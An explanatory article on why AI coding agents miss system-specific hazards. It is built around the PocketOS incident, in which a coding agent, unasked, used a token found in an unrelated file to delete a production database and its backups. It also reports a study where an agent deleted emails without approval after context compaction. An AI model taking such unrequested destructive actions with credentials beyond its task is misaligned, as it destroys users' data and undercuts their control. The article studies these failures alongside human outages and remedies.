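# Why AI coding agents miss hazards that an experienced engineer would check for

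## What a context-dependent hazard is, and one that an agent missed

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A person types a request, such as "find out why logins fail on the test site", and the model reads files, edits code and runs commands, with the output of each step feeding into the next, until it reports the job finished. A chatbot mostly returns text, but an agent can also search files, use login keys and contact outside services, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, sets which commands may run without a person's approval, and adds standing instructions to the user's request. Cursor, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses.

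Companies that run software online usually keep more than one copy of it. Production is the live system that customers use. When it goes down, customers lose access and the company loses money, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. Staging is a copy where engineers try changes first, so that a mistake there does little harm.

Coding agents often finish a task without checking whether the obvious approach is dangerous in that particular system. An experienced engineer would have checked in many of those cases.

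### Hazards that depend on the system

A context-dependent hazard is a risk that an action carries because of facts about one particular system, though the same action would be safe elsewhere. Deleting a disk of test data is usually safe, but if the test database shares its storage with the live one, the same command destroys the company's records. Editing one line of a configuration file is trivial in most projects, but in a few, changing that line makes the deployment tool delete the load balancer (the component that spreads visitors across servers) and create a new one, leaving the site unreachable until the replacement is running.

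A plain bug is easier to catch. An invoice function that skips the last item gives a wrong total on every computer, and a test with a known invoice exposes it. Storing a password in plain text is also bad everywhere, even though the program works, because anyone who can read the file has the password. A reviewer can object to it without knowing anything about the company, and a scanning program can search for it.

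A context-dependent hazard is a danger that can't be seen in the command itself. A request to delete a scratch disk and a request to delete the customer database may differ only in an identifier, a string of random-looking characters. A ban on all deletions would protect the database but would also block the deletions that normal work requires. To tell the two requests apart, someone has to look up a fact about the system. A check is an action taken to get such a fact, either before running the command or instead of running it.

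### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it ran that software on Railway, a cloud company that rents out servers and storage. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the incident, is the fullest account of what happened. It describes this sequence.

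On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key didn't match what the other side expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. Railway's *Using Volumes* defines a volume as persistent storage attached to a service; for a database, it is in effect the disk.

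The deletion needed authorisation, so the agent searched for an API token, a string that authorises one program to send instructions to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other operation on Railway's API, including deletion.

The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the volume's identifier. The request did not specify an environment, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with its backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

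Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and PocketOS resumed service using the three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Cooper had written to him that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported.

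### Where the accounts differ

Press reports differ on whether the agent was working in staging or production. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* describes a staging task, as Crane does. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure and not strictly in a test environment, and Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to production. Both outlets draw on Crane's post, which doesn't describe a decision to do either. Probably the task was in staging and a key on the same machine gave the agent access to production.

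Railway's published reply supports that reading. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent "found" a token stored on the user's machine. But Sarah Bedell, a Railway spokeswoman, told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that a "rogue customer AI" "was granted" the token. The difference matters because a customer who grants full access is more to blame than one who left a key in a file.

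It is also unclear how the deletion reached production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one specific environment. One identifier may therefore have covered both staging and production, or the agent may have picked up the wrong identifier. Neither Crane's post nor Abdelwahab's settles the question.

On 4 May, Chandler was still reporting that PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup and had significant gaps, although the same article quotes Bedell as saying that Railway had restored the user's data. The accounts differ mostly because the old backup was restored first and the fuller recovery came two days later. Abdelwahab claims that the customer has "all their data". Crane's post of 27 April confirms the recovery without giving its extent, and Tom's Hardware wrote "apparently in full". Euronews'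 *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) gave 30 hours as the length of the outage, but in Crane's post that is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery.

PocketOS's recovery of its data does not show that the deletion was reversible when the agent made it, because nobody planning a deletion on 24 April could have counted on getting the data back. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up any, and that the API call had made the backups look unavailable. But when nouvic (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, asked about infrastructure-level snapshots after a data loss around 27 April, the answer was that Railway does not offer them. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through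 a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and was told that the two were "very different scenarios".

### What an engineer would have asked

Wiping storage to fix a credential problem sounds absurd, but developers do it. Some database packages, including the standard container image of Postgres, set the password only when they start on an empty disk, so wiping a throwaway database is a quick way to reset it. Crane does not specify which credentials disagreed, and this may not have been the case at PocketOS. It does show why a deletion can look like the obvious fix in staging. An engineer who had the same idea would have had several questions before sending the request:

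- Did anyone ask for this, and is there a fix that destroys nothing? Nobody had asked. Looking up the correct credential, or asking Crane for it, would have cost a few minutes.
- What is on this volume, and which environments use it? Railway's API has read-only queries that list a project's volumes and return the details of a volume in a given environment.
- Can I undo it? On Railway's dashboard, yes, for 48 hours. Through the API, at that time, no. Railway's page on the API warns that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data".
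- Will the backups survive? Railway's *Backups* lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all of them.
- What is this token for? Crane had made it for web domains. A key that turns up in an unrelated file is a reason to ask its owner before using it for anything else.

A worrying answer to any one of these would have been enough to stop, and none of them takes long to get.

A Railway user, serendipity-sws, wanted to remove a leftover database from staging, but first asked on the company's forum whether the deletion could also affect the live one (*Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*). A Railway employee replied that the delete option in the service's own settings affects only the environment on the screen, whereas the "Manage Services" section of the project settings deletes the service from every environment. Both look like ways to remove a leftover database,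 but the second would have deleted the live one too.

It is understandable to assume that a deletion in staging stays in staging. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes each environment as an isolated instance of every service, with its own volumes, and Railway promises there that staging credentials never grant access to production data. The token in the file belonged to the whole account rather than to staging, so that promise did not cover it.

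People miss this hazard as well. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* noted that Crane did not know the backups were on the same volume. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same API call. That customer, antjanlaban (2026, *Postgress volume lost*), had two volumes attached at the same path, which stopped the database from starting, and deleted the wrong one while trying to resolve the conflict. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The engineer in this comparison therefore represents good practice, which many people sometimes fail to follow.

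### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. He published the reply, and most of the press coverage quoted it. The agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume identifier, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it had. Crane treats this reply as the agent "on the record".

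The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates a reply from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion, the standing instructions and a question from the owner of the lost data. The model could produce a plausible list of omitted precautions from that text whether or not it had made anything like a guess about staging before the call. The session log could confirm some items on the list, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or queried the volume, but Crane's post includes only the command and the reply. The log could confirm the statement about the guess only if the model wrote something similar before it acted.

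The rule that the agent quoted against itself in its reply forbids destructive or irreversible *git* commands. Git is the tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Chandler reported that the agent ignored instructions prohibiting destructive commands, and the spirit of the rule plainly covers the deletion, but its wording, as printed, does not. Whoever wrote the rule had the usual ways of losing code in mind and did not foresee that a database could be lost this way.

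### Crane's case against the infrastructure

Crane blames both vendors but calls Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's". He says they are architectural, so every customer with production data on the platform is exposed, whichever agent or person makes the mistake. A single authenticated request could delete a production volume without confirmation, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. A token created for a minor task could delete everything. Railway was also inviting people to connect AI agents to this system, and had published a promotional post the day before the deletion. Crane criticises Cursor at length for advertising guardrails that failed. But he regards standing instructions to a model as advice, and wants the API and tokens to enforce the limits because a model cannot disregard them there.

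Abdelwahab answered that the API had behaved as it always had. Automated deployment scripts rely on authenticated requests running immediately, and this request looked like one of theirs. He also disputed the point about tokens, saying that narrower ones existed for a single workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. His reply only partly addresses Crane's complaint, because workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, and Crane was also asking for limits on what it can do. Abdelwahab describes such permissions only for third-party apps.

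Railway's conduct supports Crane on the main point. The company had for some time given dashboard deletions a 48-hour grace period, as a staff member confirmed to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and after the incident it extended the same period to API deletions. Abdelwahab had himself written in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, that accidental deletion "isn't a skill issue", and had blamed the tools. Both sides had interests at stake, since Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote and Railway was defending a product.

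Crane's argument is convincing about the size of the loss, but less so about why the agent made the API call. With a 48-hour grace period on the API, PocketOS would have lost only an afternoon to the same mistake. But the missing confirmation step did not lead the agent to choose deletion as a remedy, or to use a key it had found in an unrelated file. A provider can also guard only against hazards it has foreseen, and many context-dependent hazards come from how a customer has built its own system. The PocketOS incident involved two separate faults, the agent's missed check and the API's missing safeguard.

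### The steps of a check

Suppose that a hazard really is present. For the agent to catch it, five things have to happen in order. The relevant fact has to be available, in a file, a document or the answer to a query. The agent has to think of the hazard, which means only that the possibility turns up in its working text or shapes what it does next. It has to look. It has to understand what it finds. And it has to act on that, by stopping, asking or choosing another way. The chance that the agent catches the hazard is then a product of conditional probabilities:

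P(caught) = P(available) × P(thinks of it | available) × P(looks | thinks of it) × P(understands | looks) × P(acts on it | understands)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. The last factor, for example, applies only when an agent has found and understood the danger.

As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds at four of the steps with probability 0.9 and at the fifth with probability 0.5. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.33, so the agent misses about two hazards in three even though it is good at most of the steps. Raising the weak step to 0.9 increases the product to 0.59, which still means missing about four hazards in ten. Making one of the strong steps perfect instead increases it only to 0.36. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so improving the other steps can't raise it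 above 0.5 unless the weak step improves too.

The same arithmetic clarifies the argument between Crane and Railway. If g is the share of missed hazards that an outside safeguard, such as a grace period, makes harmless, the chance of real damage is (1 − P(caught)) × (1 − g). An agent that catches 33% of hazards does damage about 7% of the time with a safeguard of g = 0.9, while an agent that catches 59% does damage 41% of the time with no safeguard. These figures are also invented, and a g of 0.9 is optimistic for hazards that no provider has anticipated.

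The formula is a simplification, because an agent can find a hazard while looking for something else, and a single alarming fact is sometimes enough for it to think of the hazard, see it and understand it at once. The formula still helps sort failures, because two agents that send the same destructive request may need different remedies. In the PocketOS case, most of the facts were available. Railway had published the warnings, and its API offered queries that would have identified the volume. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent looked, so it never reached the last two steps. It is unclear whether the agent considered, before the call, that the data might be shared or live. If it didn't, it needed something to make it think of the danger, but if it did and sent the request anyway, more knowledge about storage volumes would not have helped.

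## How experienced engineers know what to check

When an engineer stops to ask what else uses a disk before deleting it, it is usually because the situation looks like one that has gone wrong before. The engineer has rarely worked through a list of possible disasters. Most research on how this happens comes from outside software, and the best-known study is about fires.

### Recognising a type of situation

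For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents they had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. In more than 80% of these cases, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two options against each other.

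Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the study, named this the recognition-primed decision model. Klein (1997) writes in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that a commander who recognises the type of situation knows which goals are reasonable, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. The commander then imagines taking the usual action in this particular place, and changes or drops it if it goes badly in the imagined version. If events don't go as expected, the commander has to ask whether the situation is really of that type.

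At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at smoke coming from the front of the building. The smoke should have turned whitish within a minute if the water was reaching the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Men on the roof at the back then reported that it felt spongy, and he went up, agreed and ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues write that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that firefighters learn it by walking on sound roofs and bad ones. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words.

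A written rule helps only if its reader can tell when it applies. "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is sensible advice, but Klein and colleagues call it useless to anyone who can't recognize the danger. Similarly, an instruction not to delete shared storage protects the data only if the engineer or agent finds out that the storage is shared.

The model is based on interviews held after the event, and the researchers offered it as a hypothesis. In later studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers and military planners, summarised by Klein, the model fitted between 50% and 95% of experienced people's decisions. But this line of research uses tasks that have no right answer, so it treats the experts' own strategies as the standard and does not show how often experts are wrong.

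Experience also helps less in unfamiliar situations. When an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, the fire chiefs of six small towns had never seen anything like it. They spent two days unsure what to do and took the third off to plan. The fire burned for seven days, and they contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size. A senior engineer working on an unfamiliar kind of system may be no better prepared than those chiefs were.

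### What the builders of a program know

An engineer who recognizes a familiar type of situation may suspect that staging and production share storage. Whether they do depends on the particular system, and often the people who built it know the answer best. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that this is true of programs in general. He thought the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers acquire, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. Someone who has a theory in this sense, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

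Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the documents described at length a facility that already did the job. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

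According to Naur, documents can't fully convey how each part of a program corresponds to something in the world, why each part is the way it is, or how a new demand should fit in. The reasons behind a program's parts matter most for hazards. An odd line in a configuration file may be there because of an outage four years ago, but it looks safe to tidy up to someone who reads only the file.

Naur also claimed that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. That is a strong claim to base on a few cases he had lived through or heard about, and it is too strong for many hazards. Anyone could write down in one sentence that the test database is on the same disk as the live one. But it is difficult to know which of several thousand such facts will matter for a request nobody has made yet. Group B had the relevant pages and did not see that they applied. A coding agent that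 has read every file in a project may have much the same problem.

### Two cases in which people did not check

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In January 2017 it kept its database on a primary server, which handled all the traffic, and a secondary, which held a continuously updated copy. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer who meant to wipe the secondary's data wiped the primary's instead.

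Late that evening, heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that it could not catch up. To repair it, the engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything again from the primary. They tried this several times, but the copying program hung without printing anything useful. One of them suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind, so the next step was to empty the directory again. The engineer who did this was logged in to db1, the primary, instead of db2, and noticed and stopped the command after a second or two. By then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to the first incident report by GitLab (2017).

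When the team looked for the daily backups, the storage for them was empty. The backups had failed because the backup program and the database were different versions, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported the failures. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other methods were enough. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had made by hand six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying the data back took about 18 hours. GitLab estimates it lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts created after the snapshot.

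Reading the server's name before the deletion would have taken a second. Test-restoring a backup would have taken longer, and nobody had done it because nobody was responsible for it. The engineers also didn't know that the copying program normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague who was not around that night knew this, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's manual made it clear. If the engineers had known, they would have had little reason to empty the directory again.

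Four weeks later, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a mistake with far wider effects. Amazon S3 is a storage service that many websites and other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer was investigating slow billing and, following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed many more, including some that supported the index of where every stored object is. That index and a second subsystem needed a full restart, and S3 in the Northern Virginia region did not work normally again until more than four hours after the command.

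The tool had accepted an input that took parts of S3 below the capacity they needed. AWS had not fully restarted those parts in its larger regions for many years, and they had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the software for editing the page depended on S3.

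Neither company says how senior its engineer was, but both trusted that person to run commands on live systems. The GitLab engineer must have known that wiping the primary would be a disaster, but believed the command was running somewhere else. Knowing about a hazard does little to prevent this kind of slip. We also can't tell from two famous incidents how often people miss hazards, because nobody counted the mistakes engineers caught in time, and tests of agents seldom include a human group for comparison.

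### Turning failures into procedure

Companies try to make good checks depend less on who happens to be at work. After an incident, many write a blameless postmortem, which looks for what made the mistake easy rather than for someone to punish. They avoid blame because they expect people who fear punishment to hide what happened. GitLab used the five whys, which means asking "why" repeatedly, and traced its missing backups to the fact that nobody was responsible for testing them. It had named the engineer in its working notes, with the engineer's agreement, but decided to redact names in future.

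The companies drew different lessons about tools. AWS changed its command so that it removes servers more slowly and won't take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. GitLab planned clearer labels on each server's command line, hourly snapshots and automatic tests of its backups, so that a mistake would be harder to make and quicker to undo. It didn't concentrate on blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command protects against only one of many ways to lose data.

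A production readiness review applies such lessons before a service goes live. The engineers who will run the service ask those who built it about backups, monitoring, capacity and how to switch it off. A launch checklist is a shorter version for a single release. Both work best for hazards that somebody has already encountered.

Some teams hold a premortem to find hazards that nobody has met. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone privately writes down reasons why, and the team reads them out one at a time and revises the plan. In *The premortem*, Collins retells an example from Klein, who popularised the method. In a military software project, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

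In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might. This is the figure usually quoted for premortems. Collins points out that the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were good, although Klein's 2007 article on premortems presents the result as a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons.

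A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, provides better evidence. They gave small teams of experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. An independent panel judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at finding the risks that had surprised the real project. There is less evidence that premortems help people act on the hazards they think of. In studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but didn't affect whether people did anything to improve their results.

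### One request: "migrate this table safely"

A senior engineer asked to "migrate this table safely" would first ask what "migrate" means, because it can mean changing the table's structure or moving it to another database. Most of the engineer's other questions come from past outages, several of them from outages described in the GitLab and AWS postmortems. Two of GitLab's shorter reports concern single tables. *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* (2016) is about bloat, the space taken up by out-of-date copies of rows. *2020-10-24* (2020) is about an index, the structure that lets a database find rows quickly.

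| Question | A failure that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which server am I logged in to? | GitLab's engineer emptied the primary database instead of the secondary. |
| Has anyone restored a backup lately, and how long did it take? | GitLab found its backup storage empty, then needed 18 hours to copy data from slow disks. |
| Can the secondary keep up with the extra writing? | Under load, GitLab's primary discarded records of changes that the secondary had not yet copied. |
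| Does the plan need a restart? | GitLab's database refused to restart because of a setting that had caused no trouble for almost a year. |
| Will the change leave old copies of rows behind? | Bloat in one table slowed queries until GitLab's site went down. |
| Will searches still be fast afterwards? | Rebuilding an index changed the statistics that the database uses to plan searches, and GitLab's site was down for over an hour. |
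| What else depends on this? | AWS could not fully update its status page during the S3 outage because the editing software needed S3. |
| Can I do it in small batches, with a limit that stops it? | AWS's tool removed too many servers too quickly. |

The engineer would also ask whether the change locks the table, which makes other requests wait, and would probably test it on a copy of the data first. Even a test on a copy can do harm if it accidentally sends messages to outside systems, so GitLab deletes webhooks, which send such messages automatically, from the data it loads into staging.

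Few engineers would ask all these questions every time. For a 200-row table that one internal report reads at night, most of them have obvious answers. Much of the skill is seeing which questions matter for the table at hand, the kind of recognition Klein described.

### What is different for a person

An engineer who has once wiped the wrong database will probably read the server's name before every later deletion, and needn't consciously recall the mistake to do so. Klein and colleagues found that few fire commanders compared a fire with a particular earlier one, and concluded that many similar fires had merged into a type. A coding agent has no such history with a system unless the harness gives it notes from earlier sessions. It may have learned about GitLab's outage in training, since GitLab published the details, but it won't necessarily use that knowledge when it is about to delete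 something. It's not yet known whether agents could gather this kind of experience.

Engineers also have to deal with the consequences of their mistakes, while an agent faces nothing comparable when its session ends. An engineer who deletes a database may spend the night recovering it and the next week explaining what happened to colleagues, even if nobody assigns blame. This probably makes people more careful, though none of these studies measured by how much.

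People usually work more slowly too, which leaves more time for doubt. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. But working slowly helps only if the person pauses before running the command. The GitLab engineer noticed the mistake almost immediately, and it was already too late. Pressure can also remove the pause. The fire commanders made most of their decisions in under a minute, and GitLab's engineers had been dealing with problems for hours.

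Colleagues can make up for what one person doesn't know. Group A corrected group B's designs before anyone built them, and the consultants at the pumping station saw immediately what the local chiefs needed to do. An agent can usually ask the person who gave it the task, but that person may not know the answer, as Crane did not know what his token allowed. A human engineer can find someone who does, provided that person is available. At GitLab, the colleague who could have explained the silent copying program was not around at 11:30 that night.

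## Facts that the agent is never shown

Like GitLab's engineers that night, a coding agent often lacks a fact that somebody else knows. An agent has only what the model learned in training and what enters the session: the request, the standing instructions, the files it opens and the output of its commands. If the agent has no way to find the fact that makes an action dangerous, a more capable model will do little better.

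### Where the facts are

| Where the fact is | Example | How an agent can get it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository (the project's files and their history) | Changing one line makes the deployment tool replace the load balancer. | Searching and reading files | The project may be far larger than the agent can read. |
| The running system | Staging and production use the same disk, or a table has 900 million rows, or traffic peaks at noon. | Database queries, the cloud provider's API, monitoring tools | The agent needs a login. |
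| Tickets and chat | A colleague has asked everyone to leave a server alone until Friday. | Connections to programs such as Jira and Slack | Somebody has to set up the connection, and the agent has to search. |
| People's heads | An odd-looking line keeps one old customer's software working. | Asking | The person may be away, or may not realise that it matters. |

Companies often keep agents out of production for safety, but an agent that can see only staging may be unable to discover that production uses the same disk. A read-only login mostly solves this, because it lets the agent look at production without deleting anything. Someone still has to create that login, though, and people don't always know what a key permits, as Crane's token shows.

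Tickets and chat are technically easy to reach. Many harnesses connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to use outside programs. For a test of office work, *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) used MCP to give agents 82 tools, including 12 for Slack and 19 for Jira, a ticket tracker. A coding agent without such a connection won't see the message about Friday.

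Knowledge that exists only in people's heads is the hardest for an agent to get. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes between implicit context, which a reader could infer from other information, and tacit context, which nobody has documented. An agent with access to old discussions might infer an implicit fact, but it has nothing to infer a tacit one from. One engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that "some knowledge is passed down by word of mouth", and that better search is useless for finding it.

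The agent may also have no sign that anything is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a task that depended on an agreement between two components that was in neither the request nor the code. The agent finished with full confidence and submitted well-structured code, but the code failed every test, which exposed the gap.

### Unwritten knowledge in METR's trial

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with developers who had a lot of this unwritten knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to shorten the work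 by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was available.

That slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have replaced. But one of the five causes the researchers identified is still relevant: the developers relied on knowledge of their projects that they had never written down. One developer said the model "doesn't know the data", so it had no information showing that a particular line had to stay for backwards compatibility. Becker and colleagues offer this cause as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is developers' remarks.

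METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate of their own speed-up was threefold, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of such estimates.

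These later results are about speed and value. If developers now work faster, agents may be finding more of the facts themselves, or developers may have learned which facts to put in a request. Either change could shorten completion times, so those times don't show which one occurred.

### How a session loses facts

An agent can also have a fact and then lose it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have windows of about a million tokens. The projects in METR's first trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code, which at roughly ten tokens a line is 11 million tokens, so an agent working on one of them has to choose what to read. Everything it reads stays in the window and takes up space, as does the output of every command. In a long session, this happens:

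1. The user states a limit early on, such as "don't touch the billing tables".
2. File contents and command output gradually fill the window.
3. Near the limit, the harness asks the model to summarise the work so far. Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents.
4. The harness discards the old text, and the agent continues from the summary. If the summary omits the limit and no file contains it, the agent no longer has it.
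5. The next summary draws on the previous one, so losses add up.

Engineers call this process compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what it drops. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness explicitly prompted the model to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

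Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions of real users working with Claude Code. They found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 19% of them were missing from the next summary. The summaries dropped 37% of the statements about what not to do or touch, but only 6% of the requirements about what to build. A second AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5%, so the figures are approximate. The researchers suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task. Prohibitions also usually leave no trace in the project's files, unlike a half-built feature. Warnings about hazards are often prohibitions, so compaction is especially likely to remove them.

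Task scores hardly reflect this loss, so a company that tracks only completed tasks would not notice it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction came after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. That is also some evidence that longer contexts didn't hurt their work, at least within this range.

It is harder to show that losing a rule leads to harm. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those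 the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only cause.

The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model than those in leading coding products. Wang and colleagues also report that summaries kept 17% of constraints on average, compared with 81% in the Claude Code sessions. But they tested mostly small open-weight models, and in most of their tests they inserted one constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of commercial coding agents experience.

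Most sessions also end before any compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in 4.5% of Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions, with an average of 3.7 compactions in the sessions that had any. The problem therefore mainly affects long runs, which are probably the ones people watch least closely. Harnesses can reduce it by storing constraints separately. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the constraints survived. Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, according to *Harness Engineering*.

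### Memory between sessions

A coding agent loses its context when a session ends. Claude Code and Codex can now save notes and load them in later sessions, as *CoReMem* (2026) points out, but these notes don't fully solve the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, still lists forgotten conventions and repeated mistakes as a failure of coding agents.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment with such notes. A project contained two login modules with the same function, and the team had approved only one. The decision appeared nowhere in the code, so agents could not have discovered it by reasoning about the code. Agents without memory called the choice "a genuine tie", guessed, and chose the wrong module every time, while agents with a note from an earlier session never chose it. The result was the same for a frontier model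 and for Haiku, a smaller one. The numbers are crude because there were only five runs per condition, and the consistently wrong guesses suggest that something in the project favoured the unapproved module.

Memory helps much less with ordinary programming tasks. *REM* (2026) reports that, on 99 tasks, agents solved 24.9% without memory and 27.6% with the memory system it proposes, while using about 17% fewer tokens. Simpler forms of memory, such as summaries or full records of earlier work, gave no improvement. These results are compatible with the login experiment because most benchmark tasks don't depend on a fact missing from the repository. Memory is also limited to what agents have discovered, or people have told them, in earlier sessions.

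### Writing the facts down

The usual remedy is an instruction file, a text file in the repository that the harness loads at the start of each session. It is called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one. A limit written there is also more likely to survive compaction, because the agent can read the file again.

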